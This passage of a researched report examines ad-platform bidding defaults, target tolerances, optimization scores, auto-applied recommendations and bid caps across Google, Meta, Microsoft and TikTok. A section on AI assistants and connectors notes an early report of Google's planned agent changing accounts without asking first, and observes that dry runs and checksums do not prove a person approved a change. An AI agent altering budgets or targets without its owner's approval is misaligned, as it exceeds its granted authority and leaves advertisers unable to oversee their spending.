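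| Weeks after July 22, 2021 | New campaigns can no longer use the separate target strategies, except through a portfolio (one strategy shared by several campaigns) |
| From July 2022 | Google converts existing campaigns and expects to convert portfolios in 2023 |
| From June 2026 | Target CPA and Target ROAS return as separate choices |

In *A change to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized*, Thavornvanit (2021) explained for Google that advertisers couldn't always tell which of the four strategies suited them. The withdrawal date comes from Thavornvanit's follow-up notice, *Updates to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized* (2021). Google again cited simplicity when it brought back the separate names. In *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns*, Google calls the 2026 step "purely a visual change". It had also said that the 2021 change would not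 affect bidding.

The autobidder therefore treated a $10 target the same way throughout. But from 2021 to 2026, an advertiser could get a volume maximizer by leaving the target field blank, whereas the new menu lists it as a separate choice. In *Google Ads appears to separate Target CPA and Target ROAS bidding strategies*, Adegbola reports that the Google Ads trainer Charlotte Osborne suggested the new menu was preparation for August 2026, when Google changed how budget-limited campaigns treat their targets. That seems plausible, since Google was telling some advertisers with budget-limited campaigns to consider switching to Maximize conversions.

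Google doesn't seem to name one default bidding strategy for every type of campaign, but Search Engine Land's *Mastering Maximize conversions bidding in Google Ads* calls Maximize conversions "the usual default". This strategy seeks as many conversions as possible within the budget. Performance Max uses it unless the advertiser adds a target or switches to conversion value. Google's *Create a campaign that reaches new customers* suggests it for advertisers who want sales or leads, and adds that they don't need a maximum bid because the budget controls their spending.

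But Google also recommends targets. *Refine your bid strategy to get better results* encourages Performance Max advertisers to add a target CPA. *About Maximize conversions bidding* directs anyone with a specific return in mind to Target CPA, and warns that Maximize conversions could greatly increase spending in a campaign that has been spending much less than its budget.

### What other platforms start with

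Meta's default bid strategy, Highest Volume, tries to spend the whole budget on as many results as possible. According to Jon Loomer Digital, a site about Meta advertising, it applies to most campaign goals unless the advertiser changes it. The site's *Facebook Ads Bid Strategies* describes the same default under an older name, Lowest Cost, which advertisers got by leaving an optional cost field blank. Meta lists "No control over your cost" among the strategy's drawbacks. It has also retired a separate "target cost" strategy and told advertisers to use a cost cap instead.

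Microsoft introduced Target CPA and Maximize Conversions together in July 2018 but made neither the default, though it said Target CPA was that year's most requested feature on its feedback forum. According to Microsoft's *New default bid strategy*, campaigns created through its programming interface without a chosen strategy would get Enhanced CPC, which adjusts bids that the advertiser has set, instead of manual bidding from January 28, 2019. An undated Microsoft help page also lists Enhanced CPC as the default for new campaigns.

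Microsoft later copied Google's 2021 arrangement. Since March 2026, new campaigns everywhere have had the two targets as optional settings inside the Maximize strategies, according to Microsoft's *Negative keywords for PMax and other product news for March 2026* (2026). Existing campaigns and portfolios kept the old setup. A Microsoft representative told Search Engine Land that the change was meant to simplify setup, especially for advertisers importing campaigns from Google. Google began separating the names again three months after Microsoft's change.

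On TikTok, the default depends on the advertiser's objective. TikTok's *Bidding Interface* says that leaving the target CPA blank in a campaign for sales, leads, app installs or traffic selects Maximum Delivery, which maximizes volume. For reach, video views and community interaction, TikTok fills in the field with a suggested number based partly on past campaigns and current auctions, so those campaigns start with a cost limit.

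LinkedIn's default is also called maximum delivery, according to both WordStream, a software vendor, and the agency B2Linked.

| Platform | What a new campaign gets if the advertiser changes nothing | Earlier default, where documented |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Usually volume maximization | Unclear, but cost targets existed ten years before the volume option |
| Meta | Volume maximization in most cases | The same, under another name |
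| Microsoft | Enhanced CPC | Manual bidding, until January 2019 |
| TikTok, sales and leads | Volume maximization | – |
| TikTok, reach and video views | A cost limit with a suggested number | – |
| LinkedIn | Volume maximization | – |

The clearer trend across platforms is away from manual bidding. The record doesn't support a general move from cost targets to volume maximization, which Google's 2021 menu might suggest, because Meta's default was already volume maximization, Microsoft moved from manual bids to partly automated ones, and Google has now partly reversed its own change. Most of these platforms do start advertisers with a budget and no cost target.

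### The case for starting without a target

A new advertiser often doesn't know what a conversion costs. Suppose the advertiser in the four-block example guesses a target of $3. The cheapest conversions cost $4, so the autobidder buys nothing and the advertiser learns only that $3 was too low. With no target and a $120 budget, the autobidder buys 20 conversions, which shows that an average of $6 is possible.

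Meta recommends its uncapped strategy to advertisers who need to find out what bid or cost limit to use later. In *Launching with Maximize Conversions*, Jyll Saskin Gales, a Google Ads coach who used to work at Google, recommends starting every campaign with an uncapped strategy, even in a new account. In the Search Engine Land guide, Saskin Gales suggests considering Target CPA once a campaign gets at least 30 conversions in 30 days. TikTok recommends Maximum Delivery to anyone without a specific cost goal, but warns that costs will fluctuate more when competition is high.

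This argument is now weaker for Google's Target CPA, because Google now tells advertisers on its help page that they can start "with no conversion history" and that the strategy is effective for campaigns of all sizes. An earlier version of the page didn't include that statement. Google can use data from other advertisers to predict conversions for a new one, but those predictions don't determine what target the new advertiser should enter. The average cost per conversion from the trial period isn't a reliable target either. If the advertiser sets its target at the $6 average and then raises the budget, the autobidder still buys only blocks A and B, although block C is worth buying at $12 per conversion.

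Starting without a target is fairly safe if the budget is small, because platforms enforce budgets reliably. It becomes riskier when the advertiser raises the budget without setting a target. In the example, raising the budget from $120 to $440 doubles the conversions, but half of the new ones cost $20 each. Meta warns that costs can rise when a bidder uses up the cheapest opportunities or gets a larger budget.

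### Whether the default changes what advertisers choose

Maximize conversions was the most common strategy in the Adalysis sample of Google search campaigns, which is consistent with a strong default. But most campaigns using it were small, and both Adalysis and many practitioners advise small campaigns not to set a target. Most of the largest campaigns used Target CPA, so many advertisers with enough data choose a target. The requests Microsoft received in 2018 also suggest that advertisers want cost limits without being prompted.

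Adegbola writes that even small interface changes can influence how advertisers set up campaigns. That opinion is reasonable, but neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published a measurement of the effect.

Google probably has the data for a good test of whether the menu affects how many advertisers set a target. In summer 2021 it removed the separate target strategies from new standard campaigns but kept them in portfolios. If the menu matters, the share of new standard campaigns with a target should have fallen relative to the share of new portfolios with one. Microsoft's change created the same split between new campaigns and portfolios. The return of the separate names in June 2026 is less useful because Google began sending notices about targets in July and changed the bidding in August.

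### How Smart Bidding Exploration relaxes a target

Advertisers who have set a target ROAS can let Google's autobidder fall short of it by a chosen percentage. Google announced this option, Smart Bidding Exploration, on May 21, 2025, and called it its biggest bidding update in over a decade. By July it was available in all accounts for campaigns with a target ROAS, according to PPC News Feed's *Smart Bidding Exploration Now Live for tROAS Campaigns* (2025). It works as follows:

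1. The advertiser ticks a box in the campaign's settings and chooses a tolerance between 5% and 30%. If the campaign belongs to a portfolio, the setting applies to every campaign in it.
2. Google lowers the effective target by that percentage. A 200% target with a 10% tolerance becomes 180%. Any separate targets for groups of ads within the campaign fall by the same proportion.
3. The autobidder raises its bids on some searches that the advertiser's keywords already match but that its ads seldom win. In Google's example, a mortgage lender that does well on "mortgage" starts bidding more often on "how to buy a home".
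4. The autobidder learns which of these searches bring in sales. This can take an extra week or two if it finds a lot of valuable new traffic.
5. If the budget becomes too small, Google turns the mechanism off.

At a 200% target, the advertiser pays at most 50 cents on average for each dollar of sales. At 180%, a target 10% lower, it pays up to 55.6 cents, or 11% more. The percentage increase in allowed spending is always larger than the tolerance because allowed spending per dollar of sales is 1 divided by the target. The table shows this calculation for a 300% target, which matches a $10 target CPA when each conversion is a $30 sale.

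| Tolerance | Effective target | Average cost allowed per sale | Increase in allowed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300% | $10.00 | – |
| 5% | 285% | $10.53 | 5% |
| 10% | 270% | $11.11 | 11% |
| 20% | 240% | $12.50 | 25% |
| 30% | 210% | $14.29 | 43% |

If each sale is worth $15 to the advertiser before ad costs, a bidder that uses the full 30% tolerance cuts the profit per sale from $5 to 71 cents.

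An advertiser could get the same average by lowering the target. Google's *Frequently asked questions about Smart Bidding Exploration* explains that a lower target generally raises bids on all searches by a similar amount, while Exploration raises them on particular kinds of search. Exploration therefore differs from the textbook bidder, which multiplies the predicted value of every click by the same number. If the predictions were perfect and the auctions truthful, paying extra for some searches would only waste money.

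Exploring can still be worthwhile because predictions for unfamiliar searches are uncertain. Suppose the autobidder will pay up to $20 per expected conversion, and clicks on a certain search cost $1. It estimates that the chance of a conversion is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average is 4%, so the textbook bidder bids 80 cents and never wins. An exploring bidder pays $100 for 100 clicks. If about seven people buy, each conversion costs around $14 and the autobidder has found a search worth keeping. If only one does, it can stop bidding on that search. According to Google, the autobidder keeps what it learned even after the advertiser turns Exploration off, so the advertiser could continue to benefit after the losses end.

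Google also advises advertisers who use Exploration to give up other protections. It intends the feature for advertisers with "uncapped budgets", and its *Best practices for Smart Bidding Exploration* advises against maximum bids per click. An advertiser could offset a 10% tolerance by raising its target from 200% to about 222%, which would keep the lowest tolerated return at 200%, but Google discourages this because it leaves less room for new searches. If an advertiser follows all of this advice, it has no bid cap and a budget that doesn't limit spending, so only the loosened target still restrains the autobidder.

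The reports can hide a shortfall against the target. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, the average target shown to the advertiser includes the tolerance. A campaign with a 200% target that returns 180% will therefore appear to be on target.

### What the reported gains are worth

Google's *Expand your universe of conversions with Smart Bidding Exploration* (2025) reports that campaigns using the feature get 19% more conversions on average, and conversions from 18% more categories of search. Both figures come from one month of Google's internal data, March 11 to April 11, 2025, but Google recommends that advertisers test for at least six weeks. Google doesn't give the number of campaigns, their tolerances or how much more they spent. It also doesn't say whether the figures come from experiments, although it tells advertisers to run one so that seasonal changes don't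 distort the result.

Whether a 19% gain in conversions helps the advertiser depends on the missing spending figure. Suppose a campaign gets 100 conversions at $10 each, and Exploration adds another 19. If the campaign uses all of a 10% tolerance, spending rises from $1,000 to about $1,322, and the extra conversions cost about $17 each. If each conversion is worth $15, profit falls from $500 to $463. With a 5% tolerance, the extra conversions cost about $13 each and profit rises to $532.

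Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* (May 2026) gives another figure, an average of 27% more unique converting users in Search campaigns. This counts people instead of conversions, and it also leaves out what they cost. Google suggests judging Exploration mainly by "traffic diversity", the number of distinct kinds of search that bring in ads, clicks and conversions. Exploration should raise that number almost by design, so it is a poor guide to whether the advertiser is better off.

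In June 2026 Google extended Exploration to all Performance Max campaigns without a product feed, the list of products that a retailer uploads for its ads. It also opened a beta for Shopping campaigns and for Performance Max campaigns with a feed, according to Google's *Bidding and Budgeting Updates to Scale Your Growth*. Google repeated the 2025 gains in that announcement, but they predate the extension. PPC Land reports that no results were available yet for the Shopping versions, and that people who search for products tend to be more sensitive to price.

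### Promotion mode

The same announcement introduced a temporary version, Promotion mode, as a beta for Search and Performance Max. The advertiser chooses a period of 3 to 14 days and a ROAS tolerance, and can add extra daily budget. When the period ends, the original settings return.

Say a retailer with a 300% target spends its full $100 budget every day. For a five-day sale, it uses Promotion mode to add $50 a day and a 20% tolerance, which lowers the target to 240%. Without Promotion mode, $500 of ads should bring at least $1,500 in sales over the five days, but with it, $750 of ads has to bring only $1,800. The extra $250 can therefore bring as little as $300 in sales, a return of 120%, while the campaign still meets its relaxed target.

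Google already had a tool for busy periods, called seasonality adjustments, which lets advertisers adjust the conversion rate that the autobidder predicts. If a sale will raise the chance of a conversion from 4% to 8%, a bidder that pays $20 per expected conversion should raise its bid from 80 cents to $1.60, and the advertiser doesn't have to accept a worse return. Promotion mode instead lowers the return the advertiser will accept, whether or not the conversion rate changes. Advertisers can use the two together, but Google hasn't documented how they interact.

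Promotion mode's automatic end date is a useful protection. Jordan Fry, who runs a marketing company and used to work at Google, initially told advertisers to set a reminder to switch the mode off, but Google's liaison Ginny Marvin corrected this and explained that advertisers have to enter an end date at the start. Exploration continues until someone turns it off. During a promotion, the advertiser can change the tolerance but not the underlying target, according to Smarter Ecommerce's *Google’s Promotion Mode is live (Beta)*.

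Restoring the old settings doesn't necessarily restore the old results. In the two-shop market, shop 1 kept both blocks after it raised its target to $12 and then lowered it back to $10.

### Keeping the target but widening the searches

A target can also loosen in practice while the number stays the same, because the platform applies it to more searches.

| Change | Effect on a $10 target | Whether the advertiser must opt in |
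|---|---|---|
| No target | Only the budget limits spending | Usually not, since most of these platforms start new campaigns this way |
| Weaker target | The allowed average rises, for example to $11.11 | Yes, by editing the target or turning on Exploration or Promotion mode |
| Same target, more searches | The allowed average stays at $10, but covers searches the advertiser may not have chosen | Not always |

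Exploration improves bidding within an advertiser's existing targeting, while broader keyword matching and AI Max expand that targeting. Advertisers can choose broader matching or AI Max, but Google has also widened matching on its own initiative. It ended the opt-out from expanded keyword matching in 2014, and in September 2026 it began moving some Search campaigns to AI Max.

With accurate predictions, a larger pool of auctions helps. Suppose broader matching adds a fifth block to the original four, with 10 conversions for $120. The autobidder with a $10 target then buys A, B, C, the new block and four conversions from D, for a total of 44 conversions at $440. If each conversion is worth $15, profit rises from $180 to $220.

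But the autobidder has less data on the new searches, so its predictions for them are more likely to be wrong. If the new block brings 5 conversions instead of 10, the advertiser gets 39 conversions for $440, an average of $11.28 each, and profit falls to $145. The feedback loop should lower the bids once the shortfall shows up in the data, but if customers take a week to buy, that could be more than a week after the money is spent.

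## Scores and recommendations that push advertisers to spend more

Google and Meta also advise advertisers on which limits to set. Each platform grades an advertiser's account on a scale up to 100 and lists changes that would raise the grade. The advice is sometimes good. In the four-block example, an advertiser that runs Maximize conversions and earns $15 per conversion gains by raising its budget from $120 to $240, but loses by raising it further to $440.

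### What Google's optimization score measures

Google's *About optimization score* defines the score as an estimate of how well an account "is set to perform", so it measures the account's settings rather than its results. Google updates the score in real time based on the account's statistics, settings and status, the available recommendations, and the advertiser's recent responses to them.

Each recommendation has an uplift, from less than 0.1% to 100%. Where Google can estimate the recommendation's effect on the campaign, the uplift reflects that estimate. Applying a recommendation with a 5% uplift raises a score of 80% to 85%. The uplifts can add up to more than 100%, because applying one recommendation may make others irrelevant.

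Dismissing a recommendation also raises the score, so an advertiser can reach 100% by rejecting everything Google suggests. Dismissed recommendations may come back later, however.

Google infers a campaign's goal from its bid strategy. It scores a Target ROAS campaign higher for steps that would raise conversion value at a similar ROAS, such as wider targeting or a budget that doesn't restrict sales. If an advertiser bids manually, Google grades the campaign against the Smart Bidding strategy it would recommend.

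### How the score affects agencies

Many advertisers hire agencies, and agencies like to display Google's Partner badge. To earn it, an agency needs a score of at least 70% across the accounts it manages, according to Google. Those accounts must also spend $10,000 over 90 days, and half of the agency's strategists need Google certifications.

The score requirement dates from 2020. Google had previously judged agencies partly on ad revenue and growth. Its first draft of the new rules gave no credit toward the score for dismissed recommendations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEMs Not Happy With New Google Partner Program Requirements*. The draft also doubled the spending threshold to $20,000. Agencies objected, and Google revised the rules during a pandemic delay, Search Engine Land reports. An agency can now keep its badge by dismissing recommendations, without loosening any client's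 limits.

The higher Premier badge is a more direct reward for spending. Google gives it to the top 3% of participating companies in each country, and its criteria include annual growth in existing clients' ad spending. If the agency for the advertiser above cut spending from $440 back to $240, the client's profit would rise by $50, but the spending that Google counts would fall by 45%.

### Meta's opportunity score

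Meta made its equivalent, the opportunity score, available to all advertisers on June 9, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta launches opportunity score globally for all advertisers*. The number of points each recommendation is worth depends on the type of business, the campaign's objective, how the advertiser divides its budget, and how much the recommendation improved results in Meta's experiments, according to Meta's *Unlock peak performance with new opportunity score features in the Marketing API* (Redding, 2025).

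Meta's score seems harder to raise by refusing advice. It depends on how many recommendations the advertiser implements, and a secondhand summary, Swipe Insight's *Meta makes Opportunity Score optimization metric available to all advertisers*, says that dismissing them lowers it.

Meta also grades some new campaigns before they start. Loomer (2025), in *Opportunity Score and Campaign Score Explained*, found that a campaign left on Meta's defaults scores 100. The score fell when he turned off several of Meta's automated features and removed one place where the ads could appear.

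### Which recommendations raise spending

Google's *Types of recommendations* describes dozens of possible recommendations. Many concern ad text, images or faulty tracking and leave the advertiser's limits alone. The others sort as follows:

| Effect | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | 3 | "Raise your budgets" |
| Add a cost target and raise the budget | 2 | "Set a target CPA to capture upcoming traffic increases" |
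| Relax the cost target | 4 | "Adjust your CPA targets", "Turn on Smart Bidding Exploration" |
| Widen matching or reach | At least 10 | "Add broad match keywords", "Turn on AI Max" |
| Add a cost target where there is none | 2 | "Set a target CPA" |
| Tighten an existing target or cut the budget | 0 | – |

The two recommendations that only add a target limit spending, although Google pairs one of them with advice to stay "unconstrained by budget". In summer 2026, Google also used the Bid Target Adjustment Tool to recommend tighter targets, but only to prepare campaigns for its own change to the bidding.

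Meta's *Opportunity Score and Recommendations* (updated August 2026) lists 37 types of recommendation. Two of them raise budgets, and none cuts a budget or adds a cost cap. One of the two selects ads with a lower cost per result than similar ads run by the advertiser or its peers. Cost per result is an average, so it doesn't show what the next results will cost.

Google's test for raising a target CPA compares percentages. It recommends the change when its simulations show that conversions would rise by a larger percentage than the target. Suppose a campaign exactly meets its target T, and raising the target by a fraction t increases conversions by a fraction v. Each extra conversion then costs, on average,

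T(1 + t + t/v).

When v is only slightly larger than t, this is a little more than twice the old target. In the four-block example, raising the target 10%, from $10 to $11, increases conversions 11%, from 36 to 40. The change passes the test, but the four extra conversions cost $20 each and profit falls by $20. If a conversion were worth $25, the same change would raise profit by $20. The published test doesn't include the value of a conversion to the advertiser, though Google may apply other checks.

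Google recommends "Raise your budgets" to advertisers who missed at least 5% of their potential traffic in the past week.

### Changes that platforms apply automatically

Advertisers can let Google apply some recommendations without approving each one. Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* lists the eligible types, which include:

- changing an existing target CPA or target ROAS, or setting a new one
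- switching the bid strategy, for example to Maximize conversions
- adding keywords, including broad match versions, and expanding targeting
- adding store visits as a default conversion goal for the account.

Automatic application can raise spending even though budget increases are not on the list and Google promises that it won't raise the budget. In the four-block example, an advertiser with a $440 budget and a $10 target spends $360. If Google automatically raises the target to $11, spending rises to $440, the full budget.

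Google applies recommendations automatically only after someone with account access selects which types to apply and saves the choice. Google offers two bundles with the types already ticked. One of them, "Grow your business", includes broad match and automated bidding, according to Google's *Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations*. The advertiser can review upcoming changes in a queue, dismiss any of them, and turn off automatic application at any time.

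The account keeps a fairly good record of automatically applied recommendations. According to Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, a history tab shows when someone first turned on each type of recommendation, when Google last applied it, and how often it did so in the past week. The change history also identifies the user who opted in. But Google sends weekly email summaries only if the advertiser asks for them, so someone who never checks the account could miss a change to its target. The owner of a bounded AI agent could similarly miss a change to the agent's limits after agreeing once to let the vendor revise them.

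Meta calls its version automatic adjustments. Advertisers quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta adds ‘automatic adjustments’ to ad accounts, raising concerns* complained that Meta turned the feature on by default. One blamed it for a 40% drop in spending, and another said it switched off profitable ads, so the adjustments don't always increase spending. Meta replied that advertisers must opt in by clicking an "apply" button.

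Sources differ on whether the feature can change budgets. Search Engine Land says it can raise or lower them, but according to the settings screen described in Jon Loomer Digital's *What are Automatic Adjustments?*, it will never change a budget, though it can change bid settings.

Other platforms do automate budget increases, so even the budget is not a fixed limit when these settings are on. TikTok's *About Smart+ auto budget increase* describes a setting that raises the daily budget of campaigns with a cost cap or target ROAS when they perform well. It is not yet open to all advertisers. Shopee has a similar setting that by default raises the budget by 20% up to three times a day. A $10 budget could reach $16 in a day, or $17.28 if the increases compound.

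### Whether the recommendations improve results

Google and Meta both publish favorable figures for their recommendations. Google's *Optimization score now includes Shopping campaigns* (2019) reports that advertisers who raised their score by 10 points got 10% more conversions on average, and Google's *Optimize your ads account* gives a median increase of 14%. According to Social Media Today, Meta first reported a median 5% fall in cost per result among advertisers who adopted its recommendations. Meta later reported a 12% fall.

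Three outside firms have compared Google's score with results. Fluency, which sells software for applying these recommendations, examined 2 million account-days from August 2020 to November 2021. Hopkins's study for Optmyzr, *Does Optimization Score Affect Google Ads Performance*, analyzed accounts that had run for at least 90 days and spent between $500 and $1 million a month. Ivitskiy's *The Score-Rank Gap* (2026) compared campaigns within the same account, using data from Doctor Ads clients.

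| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Accounts that raised their score by at least 10 points | Median cost per conversion 12.7% lower, conversions 10.3% higher |
| Hopkins | 17,380 accounts | ROAS 186% higher with scores of 90–100 than with scores below 70 |
| Ivitskiy | 6,071 campaigns in fewer than 30 accounts | Median rank correlation of 0.05 with click-through rate and −0.05 with conversion rate |

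Fluency's figures resemble Google's, and they don't suggest that higher scores require more spending. An account with both median changes would spend about 4% less. But Fluency doesn't describe a comparison group, and an advertiser who starts working through recommendations may also improve its website or repair its tracking in the same month. Better tracking can raise reported conversions without any new sales.

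Hopkins faces a similar problem, because attentive managers probably get both better scores and better results. Only 5.5% of the accounts accepted Google's recommendations. The best results came from 333 accounts that accepted them and scored at least 90, but those recommendations mostly fixed problems such as missing ad assets or conflicting keywords, so the results are little evidence of whether raising a budget or relaxing a target helps. Accounts with scores below 70, however, had the best conversion rate. Average spending was similar at every score level, which is some evidence against the idea that high scores come mainly from high budgets.

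Comparing campaigns within an account removes differences between managers, and the relationship then almost disappears. Ivitskiy suggests that the score may measure the manager's attentiveness, which all campaigns in an account share, or that the scores may be too similar to rank, since half of them fell between 74.6% and 97.1%. The study didn't test cost per conversion, ROAS or the effect of applying any recommendation.

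*Your Google Ads Optimization Score Is Lying to You*, a related analysis on Ivitskiy's own site, describes an account with a score of 99.1% that spent 18.7% of its search budget on queries with no conversions. The account that spent the smallest share on such queries scored 48.8%. These are two of 31 accounts, and some of the queries had no conversions just by chance. If 4% of clicks convert, a query with ten clicks has a 66% chance of bringing no conversions.

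Meta's evidence for individual recommendations may be stronger, since it says it has tested each one in experiments. But it reports the benefit as more results or a lower average cost per result, and neither measure shows whether a larger budget is profitable. A useful study would randomly withhold budget and target recommendations from some advertisers and compare profits using the advertisers' own margins, but neither platform seems to have published one.

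### Assistants that can change the account

Google and Meta are also adding assistants based on language models. Google's May 2026 announcement, *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator*, says the assistant can set up a campaign from a request such as "find new customers for my hair care products". It is still in beta. Google says the assistant makes suggested changes only with the user's approval, and that the user is responsible for checking them. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta was testing better conversational guidance in its own tools in October.

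An early Search Engine Journal report described Google's planned agent as making changes without asking first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolling Out Ads Advisor & Analytics Advisor* reports that Ads Advisor, the predecessor of Ask Advisor, required approval for changes at launch and let users reverse them.

Advertisers can also connect outside assistants to Google Ads. Google's connector uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI applications call external tools. It could only read data until November 2, 2026, when Google added four tools that create ad assets, upload videos and manage labels. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* that the new tools are on by default, although Google's guide still described the connector as read-only. Each change requires a dry run and a matching checksum. These can confirm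 that the final change matches the proposed one, but not that a person approved it.

*Innovid gains Meta campaign data in NIVO through ads MCP integration* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta opened its own connector to every developer on July 16. Separately, outside software can apply some of Meta's recommendations directly, including one that adds a stated amount to a budget. Whether a person confirms each increase depends on how the developer designed the software.

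| Tool | Budget | Cost target or bid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Google's automatic application | Cannot raise it | Can change both after one opt-in |
| Google's Ask Advisor | Any change needs approval | Any change needs approval |
| Google's connector for outside assistants | Cannot change it | Cannot change either |
| Outside software using Meta's recommendations | Can raise it if the advertiser grants access | Can change the performance goal |
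| TikTok's auto budget increase | Can raise it after one opt-in | Works within the existing target |

Approval is a weak safeguard if people give it without checking the numbers. Rijo (2026) reported on August 22, in *Performance Planner gains one-click apply to live Google Ads campaigns*, that advertisers could apply a forecast to live campaigns with one click. At the time, Google was warning that forecasts might be inaccurate until August 31 because of its bidding change.

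### Unbought volume and the conflict of interest

The best argument for these recommendations is that many advertisers set their limits too low. An advertiser who stops at $120 in the four-block example misses block C, which would add $30 of profit. Advertisers rarely see what they could have bought, but the platform can estimate it from past auctions. Google also says its recommendations serve the goal the advertiser selected, and an advertiser who selects Maximize conversions has asked for as many conversions as possible.

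But the advertiser at $440 would gain $50 by cutting its budget to $240, and none of the recommendations on Google's list would lead it to do so. Google usually doesn't know the advertiser's margin, so it can't tell that block D loses money, but it also can't tell whether a larger budget would be profitable. An adviser with no stake in how much the advertiser spends would presumably recommend some cuts, or ask what a conversion is worth before recommending an increase.

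The score puts little pressure on Google advertisers, since they can dismiss recommendations they don't want and most do. Small advertisers may feel more pressure. Georgi Zayakov, a consultant quoted by Hopkins, says a budget increase would add 13% to the score of some of his smallest accounts. He usually ignores the score "unless we are about to lose our Google Partner Badge".

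## Advertisers who keep bid caps, cost caps and manual bids

In the four-block example, an autobidder with a $10 target CPA and an ample budget buys its last six conversions at $20 each. A bid cap, which limits the bid in any single auction, can prevent those purchases. With a cap of $12 per expected conversion, the autobidder stops after block C and gets 30 conversions for $240, an average of $8. If a conversion is worth $15, profit rises from $180 to $210.

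Any cap from $12 to just under $20 has the same effect, so the advertiser can enter the $15 that a conversion is worth. It would need to know what the blocks cost to find the best cost target, $8, but not to set this cap. Meta's *Bidding Overview* similarly tells advertisers to "bid your true value". Still, most advertisers leave bid caps off, and Google recommends against them for Target CPA.

### What each control limits

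| Control | What it limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manual bids | Bid per click | Set by the advertiser, usually for each keyword |
| Google's bid limits with a cost target | Bid per click | Portfolio strategies only |
| Google's bid limit with Maximize clicks | Bid per click | Single campaigns and portfolios, but not Demand Gen |
| Meta's bid cap | Bid per result, such as a purchase | Most campaign goals |
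| Meta's cost cap | Average cost per result | Most goals, but not with accelerated delivery |
| Meta's ROAS goal | Average return | Only if the advertiser sends Meta the value of each sale |

Limits per click are cruder than limits per result. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $12 per conversion and knows that 4% of its clicks convert, so it sets a manual bid of 48 cents. Some of those clicks have a 6% chance of converting and others 2%. The bid loses a 6% click that costs 60 cents, or $10 per conversion, and buys a 2% click that costs 40 cents, or $20 per conversion. Meta's bid cap avoids both mistakes if Meta's predictions are right, because Meta bases each bid on the predicted chance of a result. A $12 cap then allows a bid of up to 72 cents for the better click and 24 cents for the worse one.

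A cost cap should be set at a different amount from a bid cap. According to Jon Loomer Digital, Meta recommends setting the cost cap at the highest CPA that keeps a campaign profitable. That would be good advice for a bid cap, but a cost cap limits the average CPA, so individual results can cost more than the cap. In the four-block example, an advertiser earns $160 with a $15 cost cap, compared with $210 with a $15 bid cap.

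Advertisers can also enter the wrong number. Software that sets a ROAS goal through Meta's programming interface has to multiply the ratio by 10,000, so a 300% goal, or 3.0, becomes 30,000. Someone who enters 300 instead sets a goal of 3%, which is within the range Meta accepts but would rarely restrict bids.

### What Google discourages and what it has withdrawn

Google says a bid limit can stop Target CPA from choosing the bid that best meets the target. This is true in the example, where the $12 cap keeps the average at $8 and the advertiser misses six more conversions. But those conversions would have cost $20 each, and Google doesn't consider in its advice whether they are worth that much. With Target CPA, the limits also apply only in Search auctions, so bids elsewhere are uncapped.

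Google is more favorable to limits elsewhere. *About Maximize clicks bidding* says a limit "can help you to control costs" in that strategy, which optimizes for clicks instead of conversions. But bid adjustments apply on top of the limit, so a $1 limit with a 40% increase for mobile allows bids of up to $1.40 on phones. A mirrored copy of Google's help page *Create a portfolio bid strategy* calls a maximum bid per click a "safety net" against sudden price spikes when an advertiser moves to automated bidding.

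Google has withdrawn Enhanced CPC, an option between manual and automated bidding. It became unavailable to new Search and Display campaigns in October 2024, according to a Google email reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Saying Goodbye To Enhanced CPC In March 2025* (2024). It ended for existing campaigns in the week of March 31, 2025, according to Google's *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*. Google encouraged advertisers to consider its automated strategies, but campaigns whose owners did nothing switched to manual bidding. Google could no longer raise those campaigns' bids, so their limit on each click became firmer.

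### How many advertisers still use these controls

Manual bidding has probably declined a great deal since 2019. The CMA's *Appendix Q*, part of a 2020 study by Britain's competition regulator, reports that automated bidding brought in 40–50% of Google's UK search revenue in 2019. The rest came from advertisers who set a maximum bid per click. In the 2025 Adalysis sample, manual bidding accounted for 9% of non-brand search campaigns with conversions. We can't calculate the size of the decline from these figures, because the first measures revenue and the second counts campaigns.

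*The Impact of Bidding Strategies on Google Ads Performance*, Hopkins's study for Optmyzr, is the largest public comparison of bid caps. It dates from before Enhanced CPC ended and covers 14,584 accounts that had run for at least 90 days, tracked conversions, and spent between $1,500 and $5 million a month. Most of the accounts used no bid caps. All belonged to Optmyzr customers, and firms that pay for bidding software probably watch such settings more closely than other advertisers do, so caps may be even rarer among advertisers in general.

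According to the CMA, 90–100% of UK advertisers on Facebook kept the default automated bidding, which had no control on price. That is a share of advertisers, not of spending. On Google, the top 5–10% of advertisers accounted for over 85% of revenue in the data behind the CMA's *Appendix N understanding advertiser demand for digital advertising*. If Facebook's revenue is similarly concentrated, price controls could cover a far larger share of its spending than of its advertisers.

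More recent figures are weak. Common Thread Collective examined only $3 million of bid-capped spending in its study of $200 million in Meta ad spending, and it doesn't say whether that was all its clients' bid-capped spending. Visionary Marketing's *Google Ads Smart Bidding Statistics 2026* (2026) puts manual bidding at 3% of spending across 240 accounts. That figure isn't reliable, because the same breakdown gives 13% to Enhanced CPC a year after Google withdrew it from Search and Display.

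### Whether a cap protects the margin

Some advertisers use caps to avoid very expensive clicks. Rooijmans, in *Did you know you can set a max bid for target ROAS*, notes that when a campaign's average return is above target and it has money left, little stops the autobidder from paying a very high price for the next click. The $20 conversions in block D are an example of the same problem. The CMA also warns that advertisers who bid without a maximum per click could buy some ads at a loss.

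But a bid cap limits only the bid, so a conversion can cost more than the cap. In Common Thread Collective's data, advertisers with a bid cap on Meta paid 123% of their target on average. If the target was the cap and no ad cost more than its bid, they must have received at least 19% fewer conversions than Meta predicted. With the same shortfall, an advertiser with a $12 cap could pay up to nearly $15 per conversion. The agency still made bid caps its default because advertisers with a cost cap paid 140% of their target.

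Hopkins found no consistent effect from bid caps. Accounts bidding toward ROAS seemed to benefit the most, while those bidding toward CPA had almost double the CPA when they used caps. The caps may not have caused the higher cost, since an advertiser facing expensive clicks has more reason to add one. Hopkins also suspects that many advertisers choose poor numbers for their caps.

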